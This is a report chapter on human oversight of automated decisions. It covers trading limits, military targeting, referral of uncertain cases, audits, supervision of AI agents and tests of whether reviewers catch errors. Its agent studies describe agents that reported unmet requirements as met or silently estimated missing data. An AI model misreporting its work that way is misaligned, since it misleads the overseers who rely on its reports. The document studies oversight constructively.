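The bank in the staffing example could use the following specification. It would also help the bank show that it meets its duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to assign oversight to competent people with authority and support.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct wrong refusals while leaving sound ones in place |
| Experience | Has assessed loans without software, or has passed a test of unaided decisions |
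| Training | The software's data, error rates and typical failures, followed by a test on unfamiliar files |
| Practice | One file in 20 without a score |
| Workload | About 30 files a day, planned at 12 minutes each, with no time limit on a single file |
| Information | The full file first, then the software's recommendation and reasons |
| Powers | Can grant the loan, correct data and contact the applicant without a manager's approval |
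| Escalation | A senior reviewer for a doubtful file, and a named person who can suspend the software for a recurring error |
| Reporting line | Compliance, with no bonus linked to sales, refusals or loan losses |
| Appraisal | Equal checks of confirmations and overrides, with no target for either |

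## Overseeing decisions that are too fast or too many to review one by one

A bank can hire 34 reviewers to check 1,000 refusals a day, but extra staff would not help a trading firm whose software sends an order in under a millisecond, because nobody can review the order before it reaches the market. Decisions in automatic braking and missile defence can also take effect before a person reacts.

Some decisions are slow enough for a person to review but too numerous to review one by one. A person could judge one social media post in 30 seconds, but judging a million posts a day would take over 8,300 hours, or about 1,400 people reviewing for six hours each. Fraud flags and benefit checks can also be too numerous. People have to choose which of these cases to look at, whereas for decisions that are too fast to review, they have to set limits before the system runs.

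### Limits on systems that act too fast to review

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. The setting that activated the new code also activated a disused function on the eighth server. That function did not track which customer orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to fill them. The system made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

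Knight had people watching, but they did not stop the faulty trading in time. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because the old function then ran on those servers too. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute while staff tried to diagnose the problem.

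Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. At the average rate they grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, require several controls that could have contained the loss:

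| Control | What the trading firm must do |
|---|---|
| Operating limits | Block orders that exceed a set price range, value or volume |
| Automatic halt | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Stop function | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Staged release | Cap the orders, positions, securities and trading venues of a new algorithm |
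| Monitoring | Generate alerts within five seconds of a problem |

An automatic halt is more useful than a stop button when losses build up this fast. If an alert had reached Knight's staff after five seconds and they had taken another 30 seconds to press the button, the firm would still have lost about $6 million at the average rate. Cancelling unexecuted orders also doesn't reverse completed trades.

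Limits can block sound decisions as well as bad ones. Under the EU rules, a firm can override a block on an order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. Once an order has been blocked, there is time for human review. Designers must also decide what a safe stop would be, because a trading firm that halts may still hold shares it needs to sell, and a ship is exposed when its missile defence is switched off.

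### Maven and the Minab school strike

Military targeting is usually slower than missile defence, but AI can produce targets faster than staff can check them. In the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. This is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. The Maven Smart System, targeting and intelligence software powered by Palantir, helped them do this.

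This rate of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. One officer approving every target in turn that day would have had at most 86 seconds for each. A hundred teams working in parallel around the clock could have spent 2.4 hours on each, and staff may have checked many targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that the time operators have is "exceedingly small", but gave no measurement. Careful review at 30 minutes per target would take 500 hours of staff time for 1,000 targets, or 21 people working nonstop for a day.

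On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor says that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, and that US officials have confirmed US involvement to the media. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

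EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven software recommended the site, and reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. Both could be true, but the software's role remains unresolved because the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its record. If so, more time would not have helped a reviewer who saw only that record. A rule set in advance might have helped, such as one that blocks any target whose latest image is older than a certain age until someone obtains a newer image.

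Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But hurried decisions would still be dangerous without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, using no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

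### Referring uncertain cases to people

When decisions are slow but numerous, an organisation can let the system decide the clear cases and refer the uncertain ones to reviewers. The simplest way is to refer every case where the system's confidence is below, say, 90%. But a case that is hard for the system may be just as hard for the reviewer.

In 2018 the computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also takes account of how well the reviewer would do. For a case *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the system is wrong and *h*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer is wrong. If all errors are equally harmful and a review costs *c* times as much as an error, the system should refer the case when

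*m*(*x*) > *h*(*x*) + *c*

Suppose *c* is 0.03. If the software has a 20% chance of being wrong about a loan and a clerk has a 25% chance, the software should keep the case, despite its uncertainty. If the software has an 8% chance of being wrong and the clerk has a 2% chance, the software should refer the case, even though it is fairly confident. A bank whose clerks can review only 300 files a day can raise *c* until only 300 qualify for referral. Those are the files where review is expected to prevent the most errors.

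The rule depends on good estimates of *m* and *h*. To make them, the bank needs past cases with the system's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer, which it rarely knows for applicants it refused. Poor estimates can also be expensive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed.

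### The MASAI mammography trial

The best evidence for routing comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk scans, the software's marks on suspicious areas.

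The researchers published their final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table combines them with earlier results from the same trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
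| Women wrongly recalled for tests | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading did not raise their rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

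In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports dropping a second review for lower-risk cases but not removing human review. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from routing, because the software's marks may have helped radiologists find cancers. Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm.

### AI-targeted review of food-aid payments

US states are looking for ways to target reviews in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates ways to catch these errors before payment. Caseworkers make the original decisions, so here the software helps reviewers find human mistakes.

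The simulation compared a statistical risk score, which picks out cases likely to contain an error, with AI flags that point to a specific discrepancy. It assumed the following:

| | Risk score | AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's task | Search chosen parts of the case, such as earned income | Check one possible error |
| Time | 10 minutes for each part | 5 minutes for each flag |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |

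Chohlas-Wood also assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and that 80% of its flags would be correct. In the combined approach, reviewers checked all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched the unflagged cases.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined approach brought 26 below that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone got below 6%, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time.

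Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Under them, a reviewer corrects 7.7 errors an hour when checking flags, but only 0.6 when searching parts of cases where one in five contains an error. In one state, experienced staff took less than 5 minutes to check both earned and unearned income, which would take 20 minutes in the simulation. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, the combined approach remained cheaper in most jurisdictions. But nobody has shown that an AI system can flag SNAP errors this reliably, and the simulation did not measure delays or wrongful denials. A state should test the flags on cases with independently established errors before it relies on the savings.

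### When the system is confidently wrong

Sending only uncertain cases to human reviewers fails when the system is confident but wrong, because nobody looks at those cases. Suppose software proposes 10,000 benefit refusals, decides 9,000 by itself and refers 1,000 to reviewers. If it is wrong in 2% of the cases it decides and 20% of those it refers, it makes 180 errors in the first group and 200 in the second. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors referred to them and add none, 80 of those remain, for a total of 260. Even perfect reviewers would leave the 180 errors in cases they never see.

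Systems often make confident mistakes because they lack information. In the food-aid simulation, the AI cannot flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the documents contain no trace of it. A system can also be reliable on average but not for a particular group, and its overall error rate would not reveal this. Suppose the software is wrong about 2% of the 9,000 refusals. If 100 of those errors are among 500 refusals of people with an unusual type of contract, the error rate is 20% for that group and below 1% for everyone else.

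To find mistakes that the system makes with high confidence, an agency has to review cases that the system did not refer. Changing the confidence level at which the system may decide alone is a poor way to find them, because lowering it would refer fewer cases and raising it would mostly add cases in which the system's confidence was already somewhat low.

### Random audits and complaints

In a random audit, every automated decision has a known chance of selection, however confident the system was. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the probability that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is

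(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an auditor checks 300 random cases and finds no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be about 4.9%. When *n* random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

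If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the agency can be about 95% confident that the error rate is no more than 1%. An agency that automates 100,000 decisions a month could still be making up to 1,000 mistakes. If the auditor finds six errors in 300, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. These figures assume that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, finding none in 300 cases puts the limit at about 1.7%. To get the same assurance about a particular group, the agency needs 300 cases from that group. The agency should decide before the audit what result would make it suspend automatic decisions.

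Auditors need better information than the system had, and SNAP already does well at getting it. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine their files, interview participants again and collect new information. They can therefore find undisclosed income that an AI reading the original documents would miss.

A random audit measures the errors in decisions nobody reviewed, while deliberately planting errors in the cases reviewers see tests whether they catch them. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, the unaudited decisions still count as solely automated. People whose cases were not in the sample also need a way to complain, because the audit doesn't help them.

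The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except most small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision about their content or account. People who reported content that the platform left up can complain too. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

This directs limited staff to the decisions that someone disputes, which is sensible. But "supervision" may not require a person to examine every complaint in depth, so a platform could let software recommend an answer and have staff approve it in seconds. As with insurance appeals, a platform would also need random audits to find errors that nobody disputes.

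### Supervising AI agents

AI agents combine the problems of speed and volume. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, editing files or writing code, and can produce a long record of its actions faster than its user can read it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them.

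*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the child's price because it could not find it. Only three participants noticed this error.

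In the next study, participants judged an agent's finished tasks using different summaries of the record. They spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, but 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who missed errors often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong.

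The last study built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface. Participants who spotted a wrong answer did so faster, but overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the old interface, and the difference is not meaningful in such a small study. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the old interface. Green tick marks beside requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met may have added to their confidence.

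In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an agent that wrote short computer programs. Some programs contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of these 71 defects, and they were highly confident in the result in 79% of the cases they missed. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the compulsory tests, though the extra check was often rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work.

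The useful checks targeted a particular way the program might fail. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the total should have been zero. People who had just seen an obvious failure fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades that quickly.

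Some experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, mostly from one company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. But the developers also supervised agents by setting restrictions before they started, planning the work with them, watching them run and reviewing the results.

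Restrictions are especially useful because they do not depend on someone noticing a mistake in a long record. A company could let an agent read customer files but not delete them, cap what it can spend, and make it stop after a set number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. The company could then have the agent ask for approval only before actions that are costly or hard to reverse, so users have fewer requests to read. For the aquarium task, the request should label the child's price as an estimate and link to the page where the agent looked for it.

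## Testing whether oversight works

A bank can give its reviewers enough time, full authority and a well-designed interface and still not know whether they catch errors. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but a good reviewer and a useless one can have the same rate.

Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A careful reviewer corrects 40 of the errors and wrongly changes 10 correct decisions. A careless one changes 50 cases at random, which corrects only two or three errors and introduces 47 or 48 new ones. Both override 5% of cases, but the careful reviewer leaves 20 errors and the careless one about 95.

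Counting the remaining errors would tell the two reviewers apart, but it would not show why a result was poor. Some reviewers can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, and better information might help them. Others notice problems but rarely object, and they may just need a manager who doesn't punish overrides.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Psychologists use it to study yes-or-no judgements based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

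Suppose each file makes a clerk more or less suspicious of the software's decision. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but they overlap with correct ones, because a correct refusal may come with an odd payslip and a wrong one may look ordinary. The clerk objects when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how different wrong and correct decisions look to the clerk. Response bias is the clerk's readiness to object, which depends on the threshold.

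The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"), and the usual measure of response bias is the criterion:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-override rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-override rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(2.5%) is about −1.96. A *d′* of zero means the clerk does no better than chance. The criterion is positive if the clerk is reluctant to object and negative if the clerk objects readily.

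For a clerk with a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 3%, the *z* values are −0.25 and −1.88. This gives a *d′* of about 1.63 and a criterion of about 1.07. The careful reviewer in the first example has a *d′* of about 3.15, and the careless one has a *d′* of zero.

The next table shows how different changes might affect the clerk with a *d′* of 1.63. The sizes of the effects are invented, and the software again gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong.

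| Change | *d′* | Criterion | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 1.07 | 40% | 3% | 59 |
| Training on typical errors | 2.20 | 1.07 | 51% | 1.5% | 39 |
| Heavier workload | 1.20 | 1.07 | 32% | 4.7% | 79 |
| Bonus for each error caught | 1.63 | 0.60 | 59% | 7.9% | 95 |
| Penalty for each override | 1.63 | 1.60 | 22% | 0.8% | 47 |

The bonus raises the catch rate but makes the results much worse, because it also encourages false overrides. The penalty improves the results, although it halves the catch rate. With 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, this clerk was objecting too readily, at least if both kinds of error do equal harm. But even the best criterion would leave about 46 errors, only four fewer than with no review. To reduce errors much further, the bank has to raise the clerk's sensitivity.

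In practice, a single change may affect both measures. A hurried clerk may read less of each file and confirm decisions by default. Rewarding reviewers for accuracy, rather than only for the errors they catch, may make them look harder and also change how readily they object.

Testing only accuracy can miss a change in how much evidence people require before making a judgment. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, in some cases with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI. Those who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing sets that contained the theme from those that didn't, but they required no more or less evidence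 than others. The study measured how readily people accepted a theme, not how readily they would override the AI. Still, a similar shift among fraud investigators would mean more false accusations and fewer missed frauds, even if their accuracy stayed the same.

The same problem arises when the overseer is an AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, notes that accuracy can change because the overseer has become better at telling errors from correct outputs or because it has become more suspicious, and that these causes call for opposite design decisions.

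### A test procedure

A bank could test its reviewers in six steps:

1. Define an error. The bank might call a refusal wrong if its lending policy, applied to the true facts, would have led to a loan. It should decide in advance whether an accurate but unfair refusal also counts.
2. Obtain the right answers. Two senior lenders could decide a set of past applications from the full files, without seeing the software's score, and check doubtful facts with employers.
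3. Seed known errors. The bank puts wrong refusals from this set into the normal queue, in roughly the mix of types that the software produces. It also adds sound refusals that look odd.
4. Measure catches and false overrides, for the whole team and for each group of applicants.
5. Compare the results with those of the software alone and of reviewers working without it, on the same cases. Different reviewers should handle each version, because someone who has already seen a file can't judge it afresh.
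6. Repeat the test after a software update, a new screen design or a large change in staff or workload.

Refusals that look odd but are sound matter because, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, a test that scores reviewers only on the errors they catch rewards them for being suspicious.

False overrides are fairly easy to find in ordinary work. If reviewers override 5% of 5,000 refusals a week, senior lenders have 250 overrides to check, which takes about 50 hours at 12 minutes each. Missed errors are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 4,750 files, so the bank needs seeded errors.

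Seeding tests only for the kinds of error the bank already knows about, so the bank should also have someone recheck a random sample of confirmed refusals and add any new kind of error to the test set.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded errors for more than two decades. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which shows security screeners fictional images of items such as guns and records their responses (Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000)). Screeners look for weapons rather than software errors, but they also have to find something rare in a long series of ordinary cases.

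In the most common version, software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without the added image. If not, staff search the bag.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) prohibits the system from warning the screener that a fake image is coming and requires it to show a message after both misses and catches. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months, and the national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic.

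*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that these scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. The study covers about 1.2 million fake images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who found more of the fakes were also more likely to find the real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

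But screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fakes. One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. The average score also rose above 90% over the four years, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved or come to know the images. A bank that used the same 50 wrong refusals in its tests every year would have the same problem.

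The airport's system did not record false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles, so researchers could not calculate sensitivity or response bias. The same problem limits other findings. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to find a smaller share of the fakes after ten minutes. Tired screeners may have seen less, or may have become more reluctant to stop the queue.

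Buser and colleagues do not think fake images can replace covert tests, which also check bag searches and pat-downs. A bank's equivalent of a covert test would be an invented applicant who applies from outside and goes through the whole process, including the phone call and the letter.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, their measured catch rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. If they catch 80 of 200, the interval narrows to between 33% and 47%. Showing each of ten errors to five reviewers would be less informative than using 50 different errors, because one unusually easy error would affect five results.

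The bank has to measure the false-override rate more precisely. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 30 of 1,000 correct decisions, a rate of 3% with an interval of about 2.1% to 4.2%. If the software gets 5% of cases wrong, review helps only when the catch rate is at least 19 times the false-override rate, so the catch rate the bank needs could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. A measured catch rate of 40% suggests that review is adding errors, but the bank should collect more data before acting.

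Measuring individual reviewers takes much longer than measuring the team. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, which required an average of 214 images. At the bank with 34 reviewers and 1,000 refusals a day, one seeded error for every 50 files would produce 50 results for the team in three days. A reviewer handling 30 files a day would need more than a year and a half to see 214 seeded errors. The right number for loans may differ, but the bank should use early results to judge the process, not to discipline individual reviewers.

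Small samples can also make *d′* infinite, as when a clerk catches all ten seeded errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds half a catch and one seeded error, which makes the catch rate 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The same correction applies to false overrides.

Seeding can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). If the software gets 1% of cases wrong and the bank adds seeded errors equal to another 2%, reviewers see three times as many errors as before. They may become more alert, which is one reason airports use fake images, but the bank should not expect the same catch rate if it stops seeding.

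### Indicators of rubber-stamping

Seeded tests take work to prepare, so organisations also need figures they can collect every day. Reviewers or their managers can game any of these figures.

| Indicator | Possible sign of rubber-stamping | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Hardly any overrides, even after a known software fault | Override trivial cases, such as misspelt names |
| Time per case | Difficult files close as fast as easy ones | Leave files open while doing something else |
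| Override reasons | The same phrase in many files | Vary the wording without citing a fact |
| Reversals on appeal | Many reversals based on evidence already in the file | Make appeals harder, or settle strong ones before they count |
| Changed outcomes | Review almost never alters what the applicant gets | Make tiny changes, such as cutting a loan by €50 |

Setting a target for any of these figures would make that figure less useful. If the bank told its clerks to override 5% of refusals, the careless reviewer in the first example would meet the target.

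Comparisons between indicators are harder to fake. The bank can check whether clerks spend longer on files that senior lenders also find difficult, and whether overrides are more common where the software is known to be weak. A software fault gives the bank a test it doesn't have to set up. If an update counted debts twice in 200 files, the bank could check how many of the resulting refusals its clerks reversed before anyone told them about the fault. The Allegheny child-welfare study used a real fault in this way.

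### Planting errors in live cases

A seeded error that gets past the reviewer must not harm anyone. Airports handle this well, because the screener always checks the real bag again. A bank can use invented applicants or closed files with the names changed, and have the system block any resulting letter or credit record. The bank should not put a false refusal into a real applicant's open file, because if the safeguard failed, that person would be denied a loan.

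Test cases also take time from real ones. Twenty seeded files a day at 12 minutes each take four hours of reviewers' time, which the bank can cover with extra staff. At a child-abuse hotline, even a few minutes on a fictitious call could delay help for a real child, so tests there belong in training sessions. Hospitals can test with archived scans for the same reason. Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so results from training sessions probably overstate the normal catch rate.

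Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, but not which files contain them. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied knew about the fake images, and their scores still predicted the results of covert tests. Prompt feedback is fairer to staff and stops them from blaming the software for errors the bank planted. But airport screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake. A clerk might similarly relax after finding the planted error in a file, and should check the next file as carefully as any other.

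### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Some decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. Experts may disagree about whether a child should enter foster care, and nobody learns how a rejected candidate would have done in the job.

When a decision has no single right answer, an agency can still test the parts that do. It can insert another family's record, change a date or remove a medical report, and see whether the reviewer notices. For the rest, it can ask several experts to decide each case independently and use only the cases on which they agree. But these tend to be the easy cases, so the test will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch across the full caseload.

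An agency can also test whether reviewers are consistent. It gives two randomly chosen groups of reviewers the same file, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as the applicant's name. If one version is refused more often, the agency knows something is wrong, even without knowing the correct decision. But reviewers who make the same mistakes on both versions will still pass.

Unfairness is especially hard to test. Langer and colleagues argue that the tester must first choose a standard of fairness, and the choice matters because common standards can conflict. Suppose 10% of one group of loan applicants and 20% of another would default. A system that predicted every default correctly would refuse 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, which is fair if the standard is equal accuracy but unfair if it is equal refusal rates. If a reviewer overrode some of these refusals to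 even out the rates, the overrides would count as corrections under the equal-refusal standard but as errors under the equal-accuracy standard. The bank should choose the standard rather than leave it to individual reviewers.

### Proposals to make tests mandatory

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed that every high-risk system should have to pass a test of human oversight as part of its conformity assessment, the check a provider must complete before selling it. The simplest test would compare results under human oversight with what would have happened without it. If oversight did not prevent harm, nobody should rely on it. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials and said that a system with biases that overseers cannot correct should not go into use in its current form.

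Walter describes an experiment that shows why a test of oversight should measure decisions. A simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias, but it did not improve their decisions on average. A test of awareness alone, which is closer to the wording of Article 14, would not have detected this lack of improvement. Feedback on past decisions did improve participants' performance.

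EU lawmakers did not adopt the proposal, and the AI Act, the GDPR and the UK regulator's draft guidance do not expressly require such tests. The closest that official guidance on the Act comes is AESIA's non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which recommends a "forced error mode" that deliberately produces errors to test whether users trust the system too much.

A European standard may go further. The draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by Germany's standards body, DIN, has a clause on testing for automation bias. DIN's public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, so the clause could still change. If the draft becomes a harmonised standard, providers that follow it will have the usual presumption of compliance.

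Airport security shows that a regulator can require tests of how well people detect problems. Under the rules the UK kept from the EU, X-ray screeners must pass a standardised image test to be certified, pass it again at least every three years, and have their performance evaluated every six months. Airports have an advantage in testing because everyone agrees on what counts as a gun.

The main objection to mandatory tests is cost. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that they need specialist staff, that results may not apply in other settings, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. A checklist is cheaper, but an organisation can complete it without showing that its reviewers catch errors. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by requiring a test when the checklist result is unclear.

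It would make more sense to base testing requirements on the number of people affected and the harm an error could do. A provider could test its screen and instructions once with typical users and share the results, which would spare small firms much of the expense. A bank that refuses thousands of applicants a week should also test its own reviewers, because the provider can't know how much time they get or what happens to them when they override the system.

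## Whether the law should require a human in the loop

If an agency finds that its reviewers add more errors than they remove, it can improve the review. It can also drop the review, unless the law requires a human in the loop. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments should stop relying on such laws.

### Green's argument

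Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as GDPR Article 22 does. Fourteen insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument runs as follows:

1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on the assumption that a person will correct the errors, biases and rigid results.
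2. People cannot reliably do this.
3. The requirement therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.
4. It also shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.
5. Governments should instead have to justify the algorithm, and show that any human oversight works, before using it.

Some of his evidence for the second premise comes from real-world use. London police who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. US judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

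For the third premise, Green uses the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes sentences, in which case it must be good enough for that purpose. If a court doesn't trust the score, telling judges to be careful won't make it accurate.

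The fourth premise fits a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. According to Green, the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the detective's position well, although the detective could have investigated properly.

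### Why strengths don't simply add up

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers fall into what they call the MABA-MABA trap of assuming that a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which date back to a 1951 report on air traffic control. Machines are fast and consistent and people are flexible, but a slow reviewer can hold up a fast system, and a biased one can make its decisions inconsistent.

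Handing control to a person can be dangerous. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

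The pooled experiments showed that adding a reviewer tends to reduce accuracy when the system is better at the task than the reviewer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) describes a further problem with general-purpose AI in policing. It may do the whole analysis, whereas a narrow tool leaves the wider judgement to the officer. Checking that analysis properly takes the time and expertise that the police hoped to save.

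### How well the premises hold up

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. Pittsburgh's child-welfare screeners made good decisions about many families whose risk scores were too low, and airport screeners caught most of the prohibited items in covert tests. Green mentions the Pittsburgh study as an exception and says it is an open question how far better design could help.

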